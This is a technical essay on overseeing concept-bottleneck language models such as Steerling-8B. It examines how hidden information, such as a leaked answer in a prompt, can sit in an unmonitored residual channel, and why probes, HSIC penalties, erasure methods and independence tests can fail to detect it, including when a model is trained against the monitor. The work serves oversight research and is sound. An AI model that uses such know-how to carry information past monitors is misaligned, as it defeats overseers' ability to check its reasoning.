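The residual can change a model's answer even when it supplies only 12 percent of the winning logit. Suppose the concepts contribute 8.0 to the logit of "yes" and 7.9 to the logit of "no", while the residual contributes 0.5 and 1.1. The totals are 8.5 and 9.0, so the model answers "no", but without the residual it would have answered "yes".

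Madsen and colleagues tested whether they could remove the residual by training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with only the sum k̂ + û. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage from four options, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Its loss on ordinary text was also worse throughout training. They kept the residual because removing it hurt performance and they did not know how that harm would grow with scale. Removing it would have guaranteed that the path through the residual was closed, which no penalty can do.

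The ablation shows that a small model of this design needs the extra path. It does not measure how much information Steerling-8B's residual holds, but the architecture gives a rough idea of how much it could hold. To save memory, the designers restricted the vectors of the unlabelled concepts to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. Anything in the other 3,840 dimensions that the labelled concepts fail to reproduce has to go into ε. In the smaller models, this restriction lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80.

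Like other penalties that compare U with K, the independence loss does not involve S, so û can hold an unlabelled fact, such as the leaked answer, without adding to the loss. In Steerling-8B, the fact could also be in ε, which the reported figure excludes. However, the concept library includes a category of alignment concepts, so some safety-relevant facts may have labels.

### What "leakage" means for concept bottlenecks

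Steerling-8B's penalty comes from earlier work on concept bottleneck models, where researchers have argued for several years about how much harm unlabelled information does. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Inter-concept leakage means that the model's representation of one concept contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label does. Task leakage means that a concept's representation contains more information about the final answer than its true label does.

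A graded score can leak in both ways. Suppose a cat classifier scores "whiskers" at 0.90 for one breed and 0.95 for another. Both scores indicate that whiskers are present, but the second decimal place identifies the breed. The same leak could occur in Steerling-8B's k̂, because training for accurate text rewards any useful information that the model can fit into its concept scores. Madsen and colleagues feed in the correct concepts during much of training partly to prevent this. Their independence loss would not detect such a leak, since the extra information is inside the monitored channel.

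The penalty derives directly from scCBGM, a model of single cells by Andersson and colleagues. scCBGM encodes a cell's gene activity as a vector z, then computes both the labelled concepts ĉ and the unknown factors u from z. A biologist can change a concept, such as a drug treatment, keep u fixed, and decode the result to predict how the same cell would look.

Andersson and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty produces "local decoupling" between u and ĉ. They assume that each is a single layer applied to z, and that the average output of each layer is close to its output at the average z. They then replace both layers with straight-line approximations around that average. If J_u and J_c are the slopes of the two layers and Σ is the covariance of z, then

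Cov(u, ĉ) ≈ J_u Σ J_cᵀ

As the left side goes to zero, so does the right side. Small random changes in z with the same covariance Σ then produce uncorrelated changes in u and ĉ.

Because the proof assumes that everything is linear, its conclusion covers only linear dependence. The earlier example, in which X is −1, 0 or 1 and Y is 1 when X is nonzero, meets all the proof's assumptions. If z contains both X and Y, with u = X + 1 and ĉ = Y, then both layers are exactly linear and the covariance between u and ĉ is zero, but u completely determines ĉ.

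Another theorem in the same paper states that, with enough data, the model's edits converge to the correct prediction for each cell. It assumes that the unlabelled factors in real cells are independent of the concepts, which is reasonable when an experimenter assigns a drug at random but less so when concepts occur naturally. In the synthetic data that Andersson and colleagues use for testing, a cell's type affects how likely each concept is to be active, which breaks the assumption if the type is one of the unlabelled factors. The model still edited these cells accurately, so the method can work where the theorem does not apply. Text is more like this synthetic data than like a randomized experiment, because concepts such as legal topics and formal style tend to occur together. If a language model represents them independently, that independence must come from the model rather than the text.

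Scale is a problem here too. Andersson and colleagues rely on a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to stop the unknown factors from shrinking toward zero. But a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, however small they are. A network could make u ten times smaller, make the next layer's weights on u ten times larger, and produce the same output with a hundredth of the penalty. Steerling-8B is better protected because another loss trains û to match the part of h that the correct labelled concepts don't account for.

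### Do linear penalties change what a model relies on?

Zabounidis and colleagues compared several ways of separating concepts from a side channel. Their most informative test replaces the concepts for one image with those of another image chosen at random. If the model depends on its concepts, accuracy should collapse. On CIFAR-100, where the concepts are 20 groups of image classes, the results were as follows:

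| Training method | Normal accuracy | With random concepts | With correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Linear decorrelation penalty | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Whitening (removes linear correlation) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Neither linear method changed the results of the random-concept test. The models ignored wrong concepts because the side channel contained enough information to identify the class. The mutual-information penalty, which also responds to nonlinear dependence, made the model use its concepts without reducing normal accuracy.

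The failure of the decorrelation penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. As the paper defines it, the penalty multiplies concepts by side-channel units without subtracting their means, and it skips pairs in which both have the same index. Each image belongs to only one group, so a side channel that copied the 20 group labels exactly would receive a penalty of zero. A full cross-covariance penalty would be above zero in this case. Whitening covers all the pairs, although Zabounidis and colleagues allow it to stop early, with some correlation left. It did much better on knee X-rays, where random concepts lowered accuracy to 0.38, about the same as for a model with no side channel.

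They also tested which measure better predicts how well a model responds to corrected concepts. On CIFAR-100 with 16 side-channel units, estimated mutual information explained 86 percent of the variation between models, and cross-correlation explained 3 percent. On bird images, neither measure was consistently better, though cross-correlation did better for most of the smaller side channels. Low linear dependence is therefore a poor indicator of how much a model relies on its side channel in some tasks and a fair one in others. Nobody has run this comparison on a language model of Steerling-8B's size with Steerling-8B's penalty.

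### The case for leaving leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is misguided because concept labels are usually incomplete. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts. A version restricted to those concepts identified 47.61 percent of birds correctly. A version with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.31 percent, recognised the labelled concepts almost as well, and improved when someone corrected its concept predictions. The second version's training included an extra loss for wrong answers given after all its concepts had been set to their true values.

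The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the restricted model. But this test covers only the five largest weights, and five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points means that the unlabelled units determined many of the answers.

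On this account, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unlabelled part to hold all the information about the task that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation requires the information about each concept to be in the component that changes when someone edits that concept.

These are sensible conditions for an accurate model that people can correct, but for monitoring, sufficiency is close to the opposite of what an overseer wants. A leaked answer in a prompt is information about the correct answer, so if no labelled concept covers it, a model that satisfies sufficiency has to carry it in the part that nobody reads. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage raises legitimate safety concerns, such as reliance on spurious shortcuts, but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general.

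### Correcting a concept can make things worse

Localisation and sufficiency are not enough even for editing. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting a concept while the residual stays fixed can increase a model's error by any amount, even when localisation is exact and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

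In their construction, a is a labelled concept and b is a relevant factor without a label, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct output is a + 10b. The model predicts a with occasional mistakes. Its residual, r, is 1 when exactly one of b and the predicted a is 1. The final stage recovers b by checking whether exactly one of r and the predicted a is 1.

Suppose a and b are both 1, so the correct output is 11, but the model predicts a = 0. Then r = 1, the final stage correctly recovers b = 1, and the output is 10. If an overseer then corrects a to 1, the residual is still 1, so the final stage computes b = 0 and the output falls to 1. The correction turns an error of 1 into an error of 10, and replacing the 10 in the formula with a larger number can make the resulting error arbitrarily large.

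In this example the predicted concept and the residual are independent, so both their covariance and HSIC would be zero. The meaning of r can still depend on the concept, and the edit changes that meaning.

"Unbounded" here describes squared error on an output that can be arbitrarily large. The correction does not change the share of wrong outputs, because the model was already wrong in exactly those cases. The theorem also makes precise an earlier concession by Espinosa Zarlenga, one of its authors, that no property of the representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on how the final stage uses them.

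Experiments on bird images suggest that harmful corrections are common but usually small. Verghese and colleagues gave their models 50 labelled concepts and corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 slightly improved the average result, but in 91 percent of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. The largest increase in the task loss averaged only 0.005. A new penalty on harmful corrections reduced that share to 51 percent and that increase to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy. Corrections did more harm when the labelled concepts explained less of the task.

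Steerling-8B's linear final layer rules out the mechanism in the theorem, since changing k̂ with û and ε fixed shifts every logit by a known amount. But linearity doesn't protect against harmful corrections in general, since Verghese and colleagues also found them in synthetic models whose every layer was linear. Steerling-8B has a weakness of this kind because its residual ε is whatever the concepts don't explain. If the known head misses a concept that is present in h, the concept's contribution ends up in ε. Raising the concept's score by hand without changing ε then adds that contribution a second time.

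Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers, so that later layers can respond to it. They tested this near the end of pretraining, with another language model grading the text from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the chosen concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59), and steering had no effect at any strength for some of the rarer concepts. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. After mid-training, which included direct practice with them, the scores for steering rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

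## What does a failed probe show?

An overseer can probe the unmonitored channel U for leaked answers by running the model on prompts whose hint status S is known, recording U for each, and training a small classifier, the probe, to predict S from U. The model's weights stay fixed. The overseer then scores the probe on new prompts, because a flexible classifier can fit even random labels on its training prompts.

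The score needs a baseline because, if 70 percent of prompts contain no hint, a probe that always predicts "no hint" is right 70 percent of the time without using U. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, therefore subtract the probe's loss from the loss of the best constant prediction. This difference is the first form of the probing gap, which compares U against chance. As written, the formula minimises both losses on the same samples, so the gap is never negative, and a probe with enough parameters would show a gap even on pure noise. Measuring the loss on held-out prompts avoids this problem.

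The second form subtracts the loss of a probe on U from the loss of a probe on K. The difference shows which channel predicts S better, but not how much U adds to K. Suppose half of all prompts contain a hint, and K and U each match S on 80 percent of prompts, with independent errors. The difference is then zero, but K alone provides 0.28 bits about S, while K and U together provide 0.46, because when the two agree they are right 94 percent of the time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional measure for this purpose, which here would compare a probe on K with a probe on K and U together. The comparison has to use a loss that rewards well-calibrated probabilities. Accuracy would miss the extra 0.18 bits, since the best guess from both channels is still right only 80 percent of the time.

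### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

A successful probe gives a lower bound on leakage. Its guess is a function of U, so the guess cannot contain more information about S than U does. If half the prompts contain hints and the probe is right 70 percent of the time, U carries at least 0.12 bits about S, and a better probe might find more. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the 95 percent interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 67 to 73 percent, and even 67 percent implies 0.085 bits.

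A probe that stays at chance is evidence only about what probes of that kind, trained on that much data, can extract from U. U may contain nothing about S, but it may also contain S in a form that this kind of probe cannot decode, or could decode but did not learn to from the available data. For example, a linear probe learns nothing from the earlier unit whose absolute value reveals the hint.

### Usable information

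Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this limitation into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and ask how much the best member of the family gains from seeing U:

I_V(U → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | U)

H_V(S | U) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees U, and H_V(S) is the lowest when it does not. V must allow predictors to ignore their input, so the difference H_V(S) − H_V(S | U) is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, it is the variance explained by linear regression, up to scale. If S and U are independent, the difference is zero for every family, but a zero for one family does not imply independence.

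Usable information also differs from mutual information in that processing can increase it. By the data processing inequality, I(t(U);S) ≤ I(U;S) for any function t, so processing can't increase mutual information. In the earlier example of a variable that is −1, 0 or 1, linear classifiers get 0 bits about whether it is nonzero. Squaring the variable gives them all 0.92 bits without changing the mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information about the sender's plans as its plain text. A reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text.

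A neural network does this kind of processing at every layer. If a probe fails on U at layer 10, a probe of the same kind could therefore still succeed at layer 20, even if no new information about S enters in between.

For a fixed family of predictors, a failed probe can support an upper bound on usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information measured on a sample is close to its true value, within a margin that depends on the sample size and the family's flexibility. For linear Gaussian predictors with weights of norm at most 1, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of 0.35 nats at 95 percent confidence with 10,000 examples. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in this setting, so the bound is almost useless at that sample size. A margin of 0.01 nats would take about 12 million examples. The formula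 does not include the number of dimensions, but the margin depends heavily on the limit on the weights.

That limit can also hide a perfect signal. Suppose a unit is +0.02 with a hint and −0.02 without one. A logistic probe whose weight cannot exceed 1 gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.505, so its usable information is 0.014 bits, even though it guesses right every time. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out this disparity between log loss and accuracy and define a second version of the measure that uses accuracy. An overseer who penalises large weights to stop a probe overfitting can run into the same problem, even though the model's next layer may multiply the unit by 100.

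The overseer's choice of predictor family should depend on what the overseer wants to establish. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, object that usable information depends on auxiliary classifiers rather than on the language model under study, so they compute information from the model's own output distribution. Their approach suits questions about what the model uses. To certify that no reader could extract the information, the overseer would need the family of all predictors, for which the sampling bound gives no useful guarantee.

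### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

Much of the literature on probes deals with the opposite error, a high score that has little to do with the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe trained on activations for "walk" paired with the label "verb". The probe may learn to identify the word "walk" and output its label, without using any grammatical information in the activations.

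In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, used that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar does not help predict random labels, so they attributed success on this control task to the probe. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

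An overseer could make the same mistake with hints. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 exam questions, and each question always appears with a leaked answer or always without one. A probe can learn to identify each question and its label, and it will then do well on held-out rewordings even if U contains no trace of the hint. Retraining the probe with hint labels assigned at random to the 100 questions would expose this, as would testing it on questions absent from training.

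Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks look little like real language. They argue that a control task gives "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison and ranked the probe worst, but other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. If activations identify the word, they already contain most of what the control task requires.

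Selectivity is a poor criterion for choosing a probe to detect leakage, because it favours simple classifiers. That preference is reasonable when testing whether a model represents grammar in an accessible form, but detecting a leak requires the strongest probe available. If a large probe recovers S from U on genuinely new prompts, the information was in U, however complex the probe's computation.

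The lower bound also holds whether or not the model represents S as such. In a toy example from Guerner and colleagues, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the verb reveals 0.88 bits about number even after someone removes the direction that encodes number. Likewise, if leaked answers make prompts longer, a channel that records length carries information about S. But this correlation depends on the set of prompts, and it disappears if the overseer balances their lengths.

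Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the idea with a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. Send the first block without a probe, at one bit per yes-or-no label.
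2. Train the same probe at both ends on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so that each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. Repeat until no labels remain.

The total is the description length. For 10,000 balanced labels and a useless channel, the description length is about 10,000 bits. If 100 examples are enough to learn a rule that is always right, it is about 100 bits. If the probe needs 5,000 examples to learn the rule, it is about 5,000 bits, though the final accuracy is the same. An overseer can use this to tell an obvious leak from an obscure one. But a large description length does not prove that the channel is clean, for the same reason that a failed probe does not.

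### Training against a probe

Probes are also used as training targets, which changes what their failure means. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Neither task was inherently connected to the tweet author's race, gender or age, and the data were balanced. A classifier trained afterwards on the network's internal representation could still predict these attributes better than chance.

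They then added an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the attribute while the network trains. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the network, so the signal moves the representation in the direction that makes the attribute harder for the adversary to predict. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 percent, or chance, and stayed there. It was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data.

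Elazar and Goldberg froze that network and trained a fresh classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same data. It reached 56.0 percent. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, a fresh classifier reached 59.7 percent. The other pairs of tasks and attributes followed the same pattern:

| Network's task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
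|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed only some of the information, although judging by the adversary's score it had removed everything. The more likely of two explanations is that the network kept changing to counter the adversary's current rule, whereas the fresh classifier was trained on a fixed representation. The other possibility is that the network and adversary had overfitted together, which would have removed the information from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training fresh classifiers on 90 percent of the training tweets and scoring them on the rest. These classifiers still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent, so information about the attributes remained in the representations of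 the training tweets too.

Strengthening the adversary reduced the leak only in some settings. For sentiment and race, using five adversaries at once reduced the leak to 54.8 percent, but using two gave 57.4 percent, which was worse than using one. With ten, the network could not learn its main task. Increasing the adversary's size from 300 hidden units to 2,000 raised the leak to 58.1 percent. No setting eliminated the leak on every task.

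The concept bottleneck language model of Sun and colleagues also trains its unlabelled layer against a classifier, so chance accuracy for that classifier during training is weak evidence about the finished layer. More generally, a low score from any probe, adversarial or not, is evidence of a clean channel only to the extent that a leaky channel would probably have scored higher. Suppose half of all channels leak, and a probe stays at chance on 95 percent of clean channels and 5 percent of leaky ones. A channel that leaves the probe at chance then has a 5 percent probability of leaking. If training against the probe keeps it at chance on 90 percent of leaky channels instead, that probability is 49 percent, compared with 50 percent before the test.

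The same reasoning applies to a cross-covariance or HSIC penalty. Training can lower either penalty by removing the dependence or by changing it into a form that the measure detects poorly. An overseer who wants evidence needs another measure that isn't used to train the model, choose settings, or decide when to stop.

### What recent erasure methods leave behind

Concept erasure provides the most careful tests of this kind, because researchers use one measure to remove an attribute and another to look for it. Bias in Bios, a standard benchmark, contains short online biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers try to remove gender from a language model's representation of each biography while keeping profession.

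Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present LEOPARD, which projects the representation onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the distributions for men and women match. It measures the mismatch by the distance between the two mean embeddings under a Gaussian kernel. For a yes-or-no attribute with a linear kernel on the label, the square of this distance is proportional to HSIC, so LEOPARD in effect minimises HSIC. The version below first removes gender linearly. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods. The probes are multilayer networks.

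| Representation | Gender accuracy | Description length of gender (thousands of bits) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | – | 33.5% |

Bringing gender accuracy within a point of chance lowered profession accuracy by 26 points. The two leakage measures also rank the methods differently. By accuracy, LEOPARD with 50 dimensions hides gender best and FaRM worst, but by description length FaRM is best. On a set of 176,000 tweets with binary race labels, the description length after FaRM was 335,800 bits, nearly twice what it would take to send every label without a probe. A probe that makes confident wrong predictions can produce such a figure. Above one bit per label,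 a longer description reflects a worse probe, not less information about the label in the representation.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, an erasure method that uses HSIC directly. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to lower the representation's HSIC with the unwanted attribute while keeping its HSIC high with the original representation and, where available, the task labels. Between encoders, it realigns the representation to make the task information easier to preserve. To measure leakage, Akbari and colleagues train several nonlinear probes and report the best one's accuracy. That accuracy was close to chance for Obliviator on both fine-tuned and frozen models, while for the best earlier method it remained 12 to 14 points above chance on models fine-tuned for the task and 8 to 12 points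 above on frozen ones.

These figures show how much the result depends on the probe. For frozen BERT representations of the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger report a probe score 2.9 points above chance after erasure with KRaM. Akbari and colleagues test five earlier methods, including KRaM, and even the best leaves the score 8 points above chance. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, but Akbari and colleagues also use several probes, which should find more than a single probe would. They also continue erasing until their probes score close to chance. This optimizes against the probes far less than training against them would, but it means the final score is no longer an independent test.

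Erasure methods have quickly become better at preserving useful information. Simai and colleagues train an encoder to remove the attribute and a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output plus the true attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder can drop it without harming the reconstruction. On BERT, when gender accuracy is reduced to about 56 percent, their method keeps profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 61 percent for Obliviator when it uses profession labels and 56 percent when it doesn't.

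In theory, the loss from erasure can be small. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that, for representations with finitely many values, perfectly erasing an attribute A from X can preserve at most H(X | A) of the original H(X) bits about X. The difference is the information that X holds about A, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no attribute. On some datasets no method can reach this limit, but the bound alone does not require a loss of 26 points. Akbari and colleagues similarly attribute much of the trade-off to how a particular model entangles the two facts.

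The new methods don't guarantee perfect erasure in the trained network. Simai and colleagues prove that exact reconstruction and exact independence would together be enough for perfect erasure, but they state that training on a finite sample may not achieve either. They say it is unclear whether earlier methods remove the attribute or only make it harder to recover. More probes and a permutation test can reduce that uncertainty for their own method but can't eliminate it.

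### Readers with more than one step

*LEACE* proves that making class averages equal erases an attribute against linear probes. But the proof does not cover a linear final layer that picks its largest output, as the earlier three-token example showed. Ravfogel and colleagues show how two linear classifiers in a row can recover an erased attribute by picking the largest output in this way.

In a simple example, a representation has two coordinates and four equally common clusters. S is 1 in the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 in those at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so a linear probe trained on log loss learns nothing about S. Suppose the representation also feeds a classifier with four outputs whose weights point toward the four clusters. Each output is a linear function of the representation, and the largest one identifies the cluster. A second linear classifier,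 given only which output is largest, can then recover S perfectly, because it only has to learn which two outputs correspond to S = 1.

They generalise this to any representation that flat boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single value of S. Some classifier with enough outputs then reveals S almost completely, even if linear probes extract nothing about it. The risk is much smaller with only two outputs. If S is balanced and no linear probe beats chance by more than ε in accuracy, the probabilities of a linear classifier's two predictions differ between the two values of S by at most 4ε in total.

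Their experiment used the biographies after an erasure method had reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to within 2 points of the majority rate. They trained pairs of classifiers together to recover gender through the choice of a single output. Four to eight possible outputs were enough to recover it almost perfectly. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, far more than this attack needs, and then receives the chosen token as input.

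Akbari and colleagues note that mapping the representation into kernel features before erasing linearly protects against linear probes of those features, but not against probes that combine them nonlinearly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the linear guarantee does not automatically extend to new data, because erasers estimate the class averages from a sample.

The pairs of classifiers in the biography experiment were built to find gender. In the tests with two professions, classifiers trained only to predict profession leaked much less information about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it. A language model's layers differ from those profession classifiers because training adjusts the later layers together with the earlier ones. Where S helps to predict the text, training rewards any combination of layers that carries S in a form the linear check misses and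 recovers it afterwards.

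## How much dependence can a test miss?

Simai and colleagues tested how large a sample has to be before an independence test detects what erasure has left behind. They had trained an encoder, with HSIC as a penalty, to remove race from a language model's representations of tweets (the race labels are proxies based on dialect). Simai and colleagues then took tweets held out from training and ran a permutation test between the encoder's output, a list of 512 numbers, and the race label. They used 500 shuffles and a level of 0.05, and at each sample size they repeated the test on 20 samples with no tweets in common. The table counts how often the test rejected independence:

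| Data set | Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | Untreated | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-MENTION | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Untreated | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

An auditor who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have concluded that erasure had worked. Repeating the test would have strengthened that belief, since all 20 samples passed. A representation that really was independent of race would pass all 20 about 36 percent of the time, so the result is consistent with independence. The untreated representation failed every time at the same sample size, but this only shows that the test can detect a dependence as strong as the original one. For the dependence that remained after erasure, 0 rejections in 20 suggest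 that the test's power at 1,000 tweets was at most 14 percent.

The auditor would have done better to pool the 20 samples into one test of 20,000 tweets. In a sample of size n, chance alone produces a sample HSIC of order 1/n, so a test detects a dependence only when its true HSIC exceeds some multiple of 1/n. On DIAL-MENTION, erasure made HSIC at least 84 times smaller. If the chance fluctuations stayed the same size, detecting the dependence then required a sample about 84 times larger.

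On DIAL-MENTION, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each tweet according to the most similar training tweets, could use the small remaining leak to identify the race label 57.3 percent of the time, against a baseline of 50.1 percent. That implies at least 0.015 bits of leakage. A thousand new tweets are plenty to confirm a rule this accurate, since 573 correct guesses would be 4.6 standard deviations above chance. The HSIC test had no learned rule to confirm, so it had to detect the dependence from the same 1,000 tweets. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, by contrast, the permutation test rejected independence in half of the samples of 5,000, although none of three additional types of probe beat the baseline by more than a point.

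### HSIC in high dimensions

HSIC can also miss a strong dependence if the representations have many coordinates. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* that when the dimensions of both X and Y far exceed the sample size, sample HSIC is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared sample covariances between coordinates of X and coordinates of Y. HSIC then responds only to linear dependence, even with a Gaussian kernel. Distance covariance has the same problem.

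The cause is that in high dimensions all observations are about equally far apart. For d independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two observations is √(2/d) times its mean. That is 141 percent for one coordinate and about 2 percent for 4,096. A Gaussian kernel converts distance into similarity along a curve, but when all the distances are nearly equal, a straight line approximates the relevant piece of the curve:

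k(x, x′) ≈ a − b‖x − x′‖² = a − b‖x‖² − b‖x′‖² + 2b x · x′

The centring step in HSIC removes the first three terms, because none depends on both observations. That leaves a multiple of the linear kernel, which turns HSIC into the cross-covariance penalty. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance does not prevent this, because it rescales the distances without changing their relative spread.

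The result depends on the coordinates within X, and within Y, not being too strongly dependent on each other. Zhu and colleagues express this through the ratio of the squared distance to its mean, whose variance has to approach zero:

Σ [Cov(xᵢ², xⱼ²) + 2 Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)²] / (2 [Σ Var(xᵢ)]²)

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of coordinates. For Gaussian data the formula simplifies to 2/D, where D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² and the λᵢ are the variances along the data's principal directions. D is an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when the data vary equally in every direction and 1 when they vary in only one.

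Whether activations meet this condition depends on the network. In Steerling-8B, the unlabelled part û lies in a 256-dimensional space, so D is at most 256. For Gaussian data, the squared distances would then vary by at least 9 percent. Many language models have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, which can also reduce D. If one of 4,096 independent coordinates had a variance of 4,095 and the others a variance of 1, D would be about 4. An overseer can check the condition by computing how much the squared distances between activations vary.

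The test can still miss nonlinear dependence when the condition fails. If one coordinate dominates, HSIC can detect nonlinear dependence that involves that coordinate, but it still responds mainly to linear dependence among the thousands of smaller coordinates.

The theorem is also of limited use for large audits, because it covers only samples that grow much more slowly than the dimension. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the square of the sample size must be much smaller than the dimension, so 4,096 coordinates would allow far fewer than 64 observations. With thousands of observations, a test may be able to detect the nonlinear terms even though they are still small.

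The theorem requires both X and Y to have many coordinates, so it suits comparisons of U with K better than comparisons of U with a yes-or-no S. For the second case, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) studies the energy distance, a measure of the difference between two groups that is closely related to HSIC. It shows that in high dimensions the energy distance detects only differences in the groups' means and in their total variance. In the earlier example, prompts with a hint lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and prompts without one lie at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have the same mean and total variance, so the energy distance would miss the difference between them if these two coordinates were part of a very wide representation.

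Zhu and colleagues propose computing HSIC or distance covariance for each pair of coordinates, one from X and one from Y, and adding up the results. This detects nonlinear dependence between individual coordinates and loses little power when the dependence is linear. For Gaussian data with uncorrelated coordinates within X and within Y, the quantity that determines the power of the distance-covariance version is at least 79 percent of its value for the ordinary test.

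But the sum would still miss the four clusters, because each coordinate alone is independent of the hint. Chakraborty and Zhang extend the idea to groups of coordinates, which would detect the clusters if both coordinates were in the same group. If an overseer doesn't know where the leak is, they have to guess the grouping, and 4,096 coordinates form 8.4 million pairs. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, at a fixed sample size, no test can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional variables.

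### Falling power at constant information

Linear dependence also becomes harder to detect as dimensions are added. Some earlier simulations suggested otherwise because the problem became easier as it grew. For example, if two groups differ by 1 in the mean of every coordinate, each new coordinate adds evidence. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that a fair comparison keeps the mutual information constant or, for two groups, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In their experiments, the groups therefore differed in only one coordinate, and the others were noise. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. It also fell for distance correlation when the number of correlated coordinates stayed fixed.

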